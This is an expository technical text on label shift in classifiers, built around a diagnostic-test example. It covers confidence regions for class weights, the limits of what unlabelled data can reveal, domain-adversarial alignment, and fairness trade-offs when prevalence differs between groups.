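Their method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and around every predicted share in deployment. It then keeps all the non-negative weights that solve the BBSE equations for some choice of values inside the intervals. In the running example, suppose that each entry of the matrix is uncertain by 0.02 either way and each predicted share by 0.03. For the flagged patients, the weights must satisfy

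0.47 w(ill) + 0.07 w(healthy) ≥ 0.23

0.43 w(ill) + 0.03 w(healthy) ≤ 0.29

and two similar inequalities apply to the unflagged patients. The smallest and largest values of w(ill) that meet all four are 0.225 and 0.575. With a training prevalence of 50%, the prevalence at the clinic is therefore between about 11% and 29%, around the single estimate of 20%. Since the inequalities are linear, a computer can find the limits quickly even with hundreds of classes.

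Si and colleagues had earlier solved the equations by ordinary elimination, using intervals in place of numbers, but the intervals widen at every step. Li and colleagues proved that their own intervals are never wider than these, and the difference grows with the number of classes. In a simulation, the earlier intervals were on average about 1.2 times as long as the newer ones with two classes, and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200 or more. Both methods require each interval to be very reliable so that all of them hold at once. With ten classes there are 110 intervals, and for 95% overall confidence each must hold with about 99.95% probability.

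These regions can be used in conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Under label shift, the size of the set depends on the weights. Li and colleagues found that sets based on a single estimate of the weights contained the true class too rarely when samples were small or the shift was extreme. They therefore made each set large enough for every weight vector in the confidence region.

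This protection depends on the label shift assumption. Li and colleagues simulated five classes with two features each, then made the variance within every class 20% larger in deployment than in training. The table gives the share of prediction sets that contained the true class, for a target of 90%.

| Sample size | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds, confidence region | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
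| Label shift violated, confidence region | 91.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Label shift violated, true weights | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% |

With few cases, the wide confidence region makes the prediction sets larger than necessary, which hides the violation. As the sample grows, the region narrows and coverage falls below the target. In the simulation, coverage misses the target at every sample size even with the true weights, so a better estimate of the class mix would not have closed the gap. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied a classifier trained on photographs of street objects in Singapore to photographs from Boston. Coverage stayed below 90% even with the actual class ratios, while the wider sets from the confidence regions exceeded 90%.

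## What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The clinic's estimate of 20% prevalence assumes that the test still flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If those rates have changed, the same 26% flag rate fits other prevalences, and each requires a different correction.

### One flag rate, many explanations

The share of patients that the test flags is

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

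The clinic observes only the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknowns, so the clinic has to assume values for two of them to calculate the third. All four combinations below produce a flag rate of 26%.

| Explanation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability ill if flagged | Probability ill if unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 20% | 90% | 90% | 69% | 3% |
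| More false alarms | 10% | 90% | 81% | 35% | 1% |
| More missed cases | 30% | 63% | 90% | 73% | 15% |
| Covariate shift | 31% | 76% | 96% | 90% | 10% |

Under covariate shift, a flagged patient has the same 90% probability of illness as in the training population. The prevalence is then 30.8%, which is the uncorrected average from the first pass of the maximum-likelihood procedure.

Testing more patients would measure the 26% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of the four explanations is right. Using the whole X-ray instead of a yes-or-no result wouldn't either. Even if the clinic had unlimited X-rays and knew q(x) exactly, we could assign each image any probability of illness and get a possible population with the same distribution of images. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and notes that data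 alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

However, unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift, although they can never confirm it. Label shift requires q(x) to be a mixture of the training distributions for ill and healthy patients, whereas covariate shift is compatible with any q(x), as long as the same kinds of input occurred in training.

### How large the error can be

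Suppose that 20% of the clinic's patients are ill but sensitivity has dropped to 70%. The test flags 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 22% of patients, and the confusion-matrix estimator reports (0.22 − 0.10)/0.80 = 15%. In general, the error in the estimated prevalence is

(change in sensitivity × prevalence + change in false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)) / (old sensitivity − old false-alarm rate)

which here is −0.20 × 0.20/0.80, or −5 points. Since the sample size doesn't appear in the formula, more data won't reduce the error.

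Individual predictions are worse for unflagged patients than for flagged ones. Among 1,000 patients, 200 are ill and the test misses 60 of them, but the clinic believes that 150 are ill and the test has missed 15. The clinic gives flagged patients a 61% probability of being ill when the true figure is 64%, a difference that hardly matters. It gives unflagged patients, whom it is about to send home, a probability of 2% when the true figure is nearly 8%.

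When a disease is rare, a change in specificity affects the prevalence estimate far more than a change in sensitivity, because nearly everyone is healthy. At 1% prevalence, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12% would raise the clinic's estimate from 1% to 3.5%.

A correction can also make the estimates worse. Suppose prevalence is still 50%, as in training, and only sensitivity has changed, falling to 70%. The estimator gives a prevalence of 37.5%, so the clinic lowers every patient's estimated probability of illness. For unflagged patients, the estimate falls from 10% to about 6%, although 25% of them are now ill.

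The maximum-likelihood estimator gives the same estimates for a yes-or-no test. With full scores, it returns the class mix that fits best, even if no mix fits well. Lecestre's guarantee for contaminated data offers little protection here because a new scanner can change every image. The guarantee limits the damage from a small share of foreign cases.

### The argument for assuming label shift

The causal argument for label shift in diagnosis, which Lipton and colleagues also rely on, depends on three premises: the class causes the features, nothing else that affects the features has changed, and the recorded label is the true class.

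The class does not cause all the features when a model also uses a patient's age. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a weaker assumption that the distribution of symptoms stays the same among patients with the same disease status and age, while prevalence can change differently at each age. The paper tests this on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, split into two groups at age 60. Age is a natural variable to treat separately because most of the other features in the records are symptoms and test results. But the experimenters created the shift themselves, so the test doesn't show how often real shifts take this form.

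The claim that nothing else has changed is the hardest to defend, because whatever changes the prevalence of a disease often changes other things too. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives COVID-19 as an example, even though an epidemic is the standard illustration of label shift. The share of positive cases changed over the course of the epidemic, but so did treatment protocols, the ages of the people infected and the genetic makeup of the virus. Each of these could violate the label shift assumption by changing what an infected patient looks like to a classifier. Earlier treatment might mean milder signs by the time of the scan, and a new variant might produce different symptoms.

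*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) notes that equipment may differ between hospitals. Moving a model from one hospital to another therefore raises the same problem. Relaxed label shift is an attempt to allow for such differences. It lets the class mix change by any amount but requires the distance between p(x|y) and q(x|y) to be at most some small ε for every class.

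If we measure that distance by the largest change in the probability of any set of images, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate can each change by at most ε. The error in the estimated prevalence is then at most ε divided by the difference between their original values. With ε = 0.05, this limit is about 6 percentage points for the 90% test and 25 for a test with 60% sensitivity and specificity. The limit is useful only if ε is known, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify a small ε from finite samples.

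The recorded label can also stop matching the true class. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays showing the same patchy haze, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines a more extreme case, where the annotation standard used for one group of patients cannot record one of the tumour subtypes. None of the estimation and detection procedures the researchers tried revealed this gap. They concluded that the correction has to come from documentation of how each group was labelled.

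### Hidden subclasses

Label shift can hold for finely divided classes and fail when we merge them. Suppose a test flags every severe case of a disease and 60% of mild cases. In the training population, a quarter of ill patients have the mild form, so the test's overall sensitivity is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 100% = 90%. At the clinic, three-quarters have the mild form, so overall sensitivity falls to 70%.

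The change in the mix of mild and severe cases lowers the test's overall sensitivity by 20 points, even though mild cases, severe cases and healthy people each look the same as before. A clinic that records only "ill" and "healthy" therefore estimates a prevalence of 15% when the true figure is 20%. Recording severity in the training data would not be enough to correct the estimate. A yes-or-no test gives only two equations for three unknown proportions (mild, severe and healthy), so the clinic would also need a classifier that can tell mild cases from severe ones.

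Almost any class has subclasses. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives the example of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", which also differ in colour, size and breed. The same problem arises with continuous outcomes. In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026), the task is to pick promising compounds from a large collection, with "promising" defined as having a measured property in a chosen range. Choi points out that label shift in the measurement can change what the unpromising compounds look like as a group, because more of them may be near misses.

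A possible real example is a hospital model that predicts infections with the bacterium *C. difficile* acquired during a patient's stay. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) reports that the model's area under the ROC curve was slightly higher during the COVID-19 pandemic than in 2019. Pure label shift would have left it unchanged. The researchers suspect that their guideline-based labels for hospital-acquired infections also included some community-acquired and recurrent ones, which are easier to predict. Stricter ward precautions may have prevented more of the infections that were actually hospital-acquired, making the recorded class easier to predict. This is a hypothesis, and some of the monthly figures are based on few cases.

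If the hidden subgroup affects both the features and the class, switching to the other standard assumption doesn't help. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) derives the error of the correction based on each assumption and finds that, in general, neither correction gives the right probabilities when the subgroup's share changes.

### Factorizable joint shift

Since the data can't tell us whether to assume label shift or covariate shift, it is tempting to assume something that includes both. In 2021, He and colleagues proposed factorizable joint shift, under which

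q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) × v(y)

for some functions u and v. If u is constant, this is label shift, and if v is constant, it is covariate shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, credits Dong and colleagues with the observation that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. That makes the assumption easier to believe. A clinic might see the disease become more common and then start receiving more referrals of patients with a cough.

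He and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating the two functions from unlabelled data. However, Tasche's *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proved that unlabelled data do not fully determine them without further assumptions. With two classes, every prevalence between 0% and 100% is consistent with some factorizable joint shift, whatever the deployment features look like.

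In the running example's training data, the odds of illness were 9:1 for flagged patients and 1:9 for unflagged patients, so a flag multiplied the odds by 81. Factorizable joint shift preserves this ratio but lets both odds rise or fall by the same factor. With a 26% flag rate, a prevalence of 10% would give flagged patients a 36% probability of illness and unflagged patients 0.7%. A prevalence of 50% would make these probabilities 98% and 33%. Both pairs preserve the ratio, as do the label-shift and covariate-shift solutions in the table above.

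Tasche's equations contain an unknown constant for every class but one. Setting all the constants to 1 amounts to assuming label shift and gives the equations of the maximum-likelihood estimator, so the estimator's apparently definite answer depends on that assumption. If the clinic learned its true prevalence from another source, such as a regional survey, it could solve the equations for the constants instead.

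### Training for features that look the same

Another approach is to train a network whose internal features have the same distribution in both populations, in the hope that a classifier built on them will work equally well in each. In domain-adversarial training, one network converts each image into features, a classifier is trained on labelled training cases to predict the class from those features, and a third network is trained to predict from them which population the image came from. The feature network is trained to make the classifier more accurate and the third network less accurate.

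The justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Apart from sampling error, it states that

deployment error ≤ training error + ½ × distance between the feature distributions + λ

where λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two populations together. Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that it can increase λ in the process.

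In their counterexample, each case is a single number. Training cases are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Deployment cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that calls everything between −½ and 1½ positive makes no errors in either population. If 1 is added to every training case and subtracted from every deployment case, both populations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are then perfectly aligned, but the positives lie above ½ in training and below ½ in deployment. Any classifier that uses the shifted numbers is wrong about each number in exactly one of the two populations, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

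The alignment has matched positives with negatives, and nobody could detect this mistake from unlabelled data. A difference in class mix did not cause it, because half the cases here are positive in both populations.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that if the class mixes of two populations are further apart than the distributions of their learned features, the sum of the errors in the two populations cannot fall below a positive minimum. This minimum rises as the feature distributions move closer together, and it holds for every algorithm of this kind.

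With two classes, a simple count gives a similar result. Suppose that 50% of patients are ill in training and 20% in deployment, and that the distributions of the features match perfectly. The classifier must then flag the same share r of patients as ill in both populations. Its error is at least |r − 0.50| in training and at least |r − 0.20| in deployment, because the number of patients flagged can't differ from the number ill by more than the number of mistakes. Whatever r is, the two errors add to at least 30%. If the match is imperfect, and the shares flagged can differ by up to δ, the minimum falls to 30% − δ.

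A classifier that makes no errors in training therefore flags half of the deployment patients, and at least 30 of every 100 are false alarms. This happens even if the original images show clearly who is ill. A change in the class mix does not harm ordinary training on such an easy task, so the alignment causes all the errors here.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls these alignment algorithms fundamentally flawed when class mixes differ, and proposes matching the features within each class instead. Without deployment labels, the developer first has to estimate the new class mix, which again requires choosing an assumption. Later experiments measured how much accuracy alignment methods lose in practice.

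### What partial tests can detect

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that nobody can verify label shift or covariate shift without labels from the deployment population, and warns that a method based on the wrong assumption may do harm. It lists several partial tests, including Lipton and colleagues' comparison of predicted labels, which detects a change in the class mix only if label shift holds.

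*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) describes a test of the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the distribution of scores in deployment must be a mixture of the training distributions for the two classes, so the test checks whether any mixing proportion fits. Suppose a classifier gives low, medium and high scores to 10%, 20% and 70% of ill patients, and to 70%, 20% and 10% of healthy ones. Every mixture then contains 20% medium scores, so a clinic that finds 35% medium scores can reject label shift.

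The test can also pass when label shift is false. If the disease becomes milder, the scores of ill patients might change to 30% low, 20% medium and 50% high. At a true prevalence of 20%, the clinic then sees 62% low, 20% medium and 18% high scores, exactly what it would see at a prevalence of 13.3% if ill patients' scores had not changed. The test passes, and the prevalence estimate is a third too low. A yes-or-no test is even less able to detect such a change, because some mixture fits any flag rate between 10% and 90%.

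Tasche's 2023 paper suggests another check. If label shift holds, it also holds within each age group, so estimating prevalence separately for young and old patients and combining the results should give the same answer as a single estimate for everyone. Suppose the test detects the disease in 95% of older patients who have it and 75% of younger ones, with a false-alarm rate of 10% for both. If three-quarters of the ill patients in the training data were old, overall sensitivity there was 90%. If three-quarters of the ill patients at the clinic are young, overall sensitivity there is 80%. At a true prevalence of 20%, the single estimate is 17.5% and the combined estimate is 20%, so label shift does not hold.

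This check works only if the developer splits patients by the characteristic that matters. According to Tasche, how to find that characteristic without guidance from theory is an open research problem. The check can also miss a change that affects all the groups alike. If a new variant reduces sensitivity by the same proportion in every age group, every estimate falls, and the single and combined figures can still agree.

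### What deployment labels add

Even a few confirmed diagnoses can distinguish between explanations that unlabelled data cannot, however much of it there is. In the running example, 69% of flagged patients are ill under label shift, but only 35% are if specificity has instead fallen to 81%. Following up 30 flagged patients would usually be enough to tell which has happened. A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect this way because it shows up mainly among unflagged patients, whom clinics seldom follow up. In the example where sensitivity drops to 70%, a random sample of 200 unflagged patients would contain about 15 who are ill, compared with the four implied by the clinic's estimate.

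*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) considers users who already have a proposed correction, for example from a regulator or from expert knowledge, and want to check it as labels arrive, often one at a time. For estimating the size of a shift, the paper still recommends methods based on unlabelled data, such as the confusion-matrix estimator, provided there are enough cases and the problem is well conditioned.

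Guarantees for every class require many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies conformal prediction sets that must include the true class at least a set proportion of the time, such as 90%, for each class separately. Returning every class would always satisfy this but be useless. To keep the sets small, the developer needs a score threshold for each class, and the right threshold depends on how members of that class score in deployment.

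Han and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot determine these thresholds when p and q can differ in any way. Suppose some X-rays show a dense shadow and others a faint one. In one possible population, only the dense shadows come from pneumonia, while in another, many of the faint ones do too. The X-rays are identical in both populations. A rule that protects pneumonia patients in the second population must list pneumonia for many faint shadows, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first.

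With labels, the thresholds become estimable, and the paper gives the cost. For K classes and an allowed error of ε in each threshold, the total number of labels grows in proportion to

K × log K / ε²

Halving the allowed error therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. The factor log K arises because all the thresholds must be right at once. Han and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance, but they left open whether a method that chooses cases adaptively could.

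Their procedure also needs a minimum number of labels before it can exclude a class from any set. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it needs 42 labels per class when there are two classes and 74 when there are 60. A clinic that labels patients at random would need about 210 diagnoses to find 42 ill patients at 20% prevalence, and about 4,200 at 1%. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. They drew enough labels to average the required 91 per class, but about 59% of the classes still had no usable threshold.

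In their experiments on real data, coverage was much lower for the worst class than overall. They calibrated a system for recognising 60 human actions on one group of people and applied it to another, with a single threshold for all actions and a target coverage of 90%. The prediction sets contained the true action 88% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time for the worst action. Using separate thresholds for each action, calibrated on the original group, raised the worst figure to 77%. On a different dataset that shared five actions with the first, overall coverage was about 50%, coverage of the worst action was zero, and separate thresholds made almost no difference.

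Old labels cannot always make up for a shortage of new ones. Choi considers adding unpromising compounds from an earlier collection to a small random sample from a new one. If the two sets of compounds score alike, pooling them can help find more promising candidates. Choi also derives a correction that controls the false-discovery rate when their scores may differ, but the corrected method never selects a compound that the new sample alone would exclude.

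## What the mathematics says about groups with different class mixes

So far, we have used a single prevalence for the whole clinic, but prevalence can differ between groups of patients defined by attributes such as sex, age or ethnicity. Suppose the clinic sees two groups of equal size, and 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill. The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups.

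| Per 1,000 patients | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Flag rate | 26% | 18% |
| Precision | 69% | 50% |

Whether the test treats the groups equally depends on what we compare. In either group, an ill patient has a 10% chance of being missed and a healthy patient has a 10% chance of a false alarm. But the test flags a larger share of the first group, and a flagged patient in the second group is less likely to be ill.

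### Why fairness criteria conflict

A fairness criterion requires some measure of a classifier's behaviour to be the same in every group. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, demographic parity requires equal flag rates, and predictive parity requires equal precision. Calibration within each group is the counterpart of predictive parity for scores.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how prevalence ties these measures together. In a group with prevalence p, true alarms make up a share p × sensitivity of all patients, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. The ratio of false to true alarms is also (1 − precision)/precision. Combining the two gives

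false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, their false-alarm rates must be proportional to their odds of illness. In the example, these odds are 1:4 and 1:9. Raising the second group's precision to 69% without losing sensitivity would require a false-alarm rate of 4.4% in that group, compared with 10% in the first. Healthy patients in the first group would then be 2.25 times as likely to get a false alarm as those in the second.

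There are two exceptions. If prevalence is the same in both groups, all the measures can be equal. And if the test never gives a false positive, its precision is 100% in both groups whatever their prevalence, even if it misses some ill patients.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label had equal precision in both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and sensitivity, this difference in prevalence alone would make the false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

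Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for ill patients in both groups, and the same average score for healthy patients in both groups. Call these two averages m₁ and m₀. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, so

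0.20 = m₀ + 0.20(m₁ − m₀)

0.10 = m₀ + 0.10(m₁ − m₀)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every ill patient must score 1 and every healthy patient 0. The only exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal prevalence. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of these exceptions.

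Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace such conflicts back to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They prove that when prevalence differs, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy any two of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution within each class, and the same meaning for each score. For a yes-or-no decision, they also give the minimum size of the conflict:

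difference in prevalence × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) ≤ gap in flag rates + larger gap in error rates

The clinic's test is exactly at this limit, since its flag rates differ by 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 percentage points. The clinic could narrow that gap by accepting a gap in error rates, but it could not reduce the total without making the test less informative.

The conflict can be small in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models close to satisfying the conflicting criteria once the researchers accepted small gaps. The inequality suggests that this is more likely when the two prevalences are close. If they were 11% and 10%, the minimum total gap would be only 0.8 points.

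Another way to reduce the conflict is to require calibration for the score and equal error rates for the decision. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a common cut-off can satisfy both requirements if the features are informative enough. Suppose the clinic gives flagged patients a score of 0.69 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, and unflagged patients 0.03 and 0.01. These scores are calibrated in each group, and any common cut-off between 0.03 and 0.50 reproduces the original test, with equal error rates but unequal precision. A cut-off of 0.60 would flag nobody in the second group.

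*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that groups can have both equal error rates and equal precision if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. By Chouldechova's equation, a test that raises false alarms can have both only if these changes make prevalence equal across the groups. That could conceivably happen with loan defaults, but whether someone has an infection does not depend on a clinic's cut-off.

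### When prevalence changes in one group

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens to the criteria when prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups. Under group-specific prevalence shift,

p(x | y, a) = q(x | y, a)

for every class y and group a, while the prevalence within each group can change. With a single group, this is ordinary label shift. With several groups, label shift can fail for the clinic as a whole. If ill patients look different in the two groups, a rise in one group's prevalence changes what ill patients look like on average, just as a change in the mix of mild and severe cases does.

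Suppose both groups start with 10% prevalence. The test flags 18% of each group, with 50% precision in both, so it satisfies all the criteria. Prevalence in the first group then doubles to 20%.

Error rates within each group don't change, for the same reason as under ordinary label shift. Each rate is calculated over a single class, and the cases in that class look the same as before. A classifier that satisfied equalised odds in training therefore still does in deployment.

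The flag rate changes with prevalence because it equals 0.10 + 0.80 × prevalence for this test. In the first group, the flag rate rises from 18% to 26% and precision rises from 50% to 69%. The second group's flag rate and precision stay the same, so demographic parity and predictive parity no longer hold.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that two groups with equal flag rates will still have equal rates after a shift in class mix only if the classifier is useless or the changes in prevalence balance. If the classifier works equally well in both groups, prevalence must change by the same number of percentage points in each. If sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate is 0.80 in one group and 0.40 in the other, prevalence must change twice as much in the second.

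In the simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 for every size of shift, while the gap in flag rates rose from near zero to more than 0.2. The results confirm the algebra but don't show how common such shifts are, because the simulations were designed to keep p(x | y, a) fixed.

They also tested a method that estimates each group's prevalence from unlabelled data, corrects the scores and then sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise flag rates. In a simulation where two groups swapped prevalences of 30% and 50%, the method reduced the gap in flag rates from 0.106 to 0.020, and accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%. But the gap in error rates, which is the sum of the differences in sensitivity and false-alarm rate, rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. Separate cut-offs without the prevalence correction reduced the flag-rate gap almost as much, to 0.023, because measuring flag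 rates doesn't require knowing the prevalence.

### One correction for both groups

A clinic that ignores groups would estimate one prevalence and use it to correct every score. Suppose two groups of equal size both had 10% prevalence in the training data, and prevalence in the first has since risen to 20%, which makes overall prevalence 15%. The pooled weights are 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 for illness and 0.85/0.90 = 0.94 for health, while the correct weights for the first group are 2 and 0.89.

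| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score after pooled correction | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correct probability | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The pooled correction makes the first group's scores more accurate and the second group's less accurate. A doctor who treats patients with at least a 60% probability of illness would now treat everyone the test flags in the second group, although half of them are healthy.

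An overall calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem. Among 1,000 patients from each group, the test flags 440 in total, of whom 270 (61%) are ill, which matches the pooled correction.

Pooled monitoring can also miss a shift. If prevalence fell from 20% to 10% in one group and rose from 10% to 20% in the other, the overall flag rate would stay at 22%. A test that compares overall predictions would not detect this, although both groups' scores would need correction.

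### Why small groups are hard to correct

One solution is to estimate prevalence separately in each group, but each estimate then relies on fewer patients. Assuming the test's error rates are known exactly, the table shows the 95% margin of error for the first group's estimate and the resulting range for a flagged patient's probability of illness.

| Unlabelled patients in the group | Margin on 20% prevalence | Probability of illness if flagged |
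|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10.7 points | 48% to 80% |
| 500 | ±4.8 points | 62% to 75% |
| 1,000 | ±3.4 points | 64% to 73% |
| 10,000 | ±1.1 points | 68% to 71% |

The clinic must also estimate the group's error rates from labelled cases. One hundred labelled cases at 10% prevalence include only ten ill patients, so one extra miss changes the estimated sensitivity by ten points. Errors in the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from the 90 healthy patients, affect the prevalence estimate more strongly than errors in sensitivity do. Estimating both rates from so few cases raises the margin from 11 to about 13 points for 100 unlabelled patients, and from 1 to about 8 points for 10,000. Collecting more unlabelled data would barely reduce that 8-point margin, because most of it comes from the small labelled sample.

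Asiaee and Aryan's bound on the error in the estimated flag-rate gap has the same structure. For each group, it adds two terms, one that shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases and one that does so with the number of labelled cases. The smallest group therefore contributes most of the uncertainty. In their simulation, bringing the flag-rate gap below 0.05 took about 500 unlabelled cases per group.

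Pooling can be the better choice for very small groups. In the example, the pooled estimate of 15% is wrong by 5 points in each group, however many patients the clinic sees. If we also count sampling error and assume the error rates are known, the pooled estimate is closer to the truth on average than a separate estimate when the first group has fewer than about 70 patients, or the second fewer than about 40. If the two prevalences differed by 2 points instead of 10, these thresholds would be roughly 25 times as high.

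A compromise is to move each group's estimate part of the way towards the pooled one. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study a related problem in which the groups' shares of the population change but the prevalence within each group stays the same. They prove that partial correction gives the lowest bound on expected error when data are limited. If a group makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the deployment population, its best training weight lies between those figures, and is closer to 10% when the group has few examples. The same trade-off between bias and noise applies to prevalence estimates.

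If the clinic has the resources to confirm some diagnoses, it can choose patients from every group rather than at random. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends this stratified sampling as a more efficient way to estimate prevalence.

### Removing group information from features

Some developers try to avoid differences between groups by removing group information from the model. A neural network trained only to recognise diseases in X-rays often still encodes the patient's sex or ethnicity in its internal features, from which a second classifier can recover these attributes. Developers worry that the network uses them as shortcuts.

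Parikh, Petersen and colleagues argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (preprint, September 2026) that removing the information can create new bias. They distinguish two aims. Marginal invariance means the features have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance means the features have the same distribution among ill patients in every group, and likewise among healthy patients.

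Marginal invariance forces equal flag rates, just as aligning the features of the training and deployment populations does. Suppose the original images show perfectly who is ill, and prevalence is again 20% and 10%. A marginally invariant classifier might flag 15% of each group, missing a quarter of the ill patients in the first group and none in the second, and giving false alarms to about 6% of the healthy patients in the second. By the same counting argument as before, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 10% whatever share it flags.

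Class-conditional invariance instead gives equal error rates, which stay equal when prevalence changes in one group. But the scores cannot in general remain calibrated within groups, and if ill patients in one group have more severe disease, matching the features hides that difference. Smola and Smola prove that features with both marginal and class-conditional invariance carry no information about the class when prevalence differs between groups.

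Parikh and colleagues tested both aims on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the differences in prevalence, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with lower prevalence in the tabular data and from women in the X-ray data. The table gives the resulting gaps in error rates.

| Task | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
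| Adult (income) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal invariance widened the gap on four tabular datasets but narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. It reduced the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data and by 0.01 on the X-rays. It also widened the gap in precision on all seven tasks. Class-conditional invariance reduced the area under the curve by at most 0.03. It failed only on Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 cases in a class.

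These mixed results are consistent with the mathematics. When prevalence differs, marginal invariance makes some gap in error rates unavoidable, but ordinary training may produce a larger one. None of the methods removed all the group information. On the X-ray tasks, a separate classifier could still identify the patient's group with an area under the curve of 0.62 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also left much of this information in place. That would not explain the improvement on COMPAS, where removal was about as thorough as on Adult. The experiments support a warning against marginal invariance when prevalence differs substantially, but they don't show that it always makes error rates less equal.

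### Separate thresholds for each group

Instead of changing the features, a developer can set a different cut-off for each group. This can serve two quite different purposes.

One purpose is to apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose the clinic treats patients whose probability of illness is at least 50%. After prevalence in the first group rises from 10% to 20%, the matching raw cut-off is 0.31 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. Using the same raw cut-off for both groups would leave some patients in the first untreated even though they are as likely to be ill as some treated patients in the second.

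The other purpose is to equalise error rates or flag rates, which usually means applying different standards to people with the same risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30% and a score calibrated in both. Separate cut-offs can close the gap in error rates, which no common cut-off does. Smola and Smola show that separate cut-offs, with some random variation from person to person, achieve the best possible trade-off for decisions based on a score. In their experiments, equalising error rates exactly made predictions less accurate for the group that was easier to predict and did not change accuracy for the other group.

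Which error rate to equalise depends on how the classifier is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-alarm rates for decisions about detention, and calibration for a score that a physician interprets using a single threshold. Chouldechova calculates how unequal false-alarm rates affect time served. If the rates are 10% and 4.4% and flagged defendants receive sentences two years longer, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.3 months longer in the group with the higher rate.

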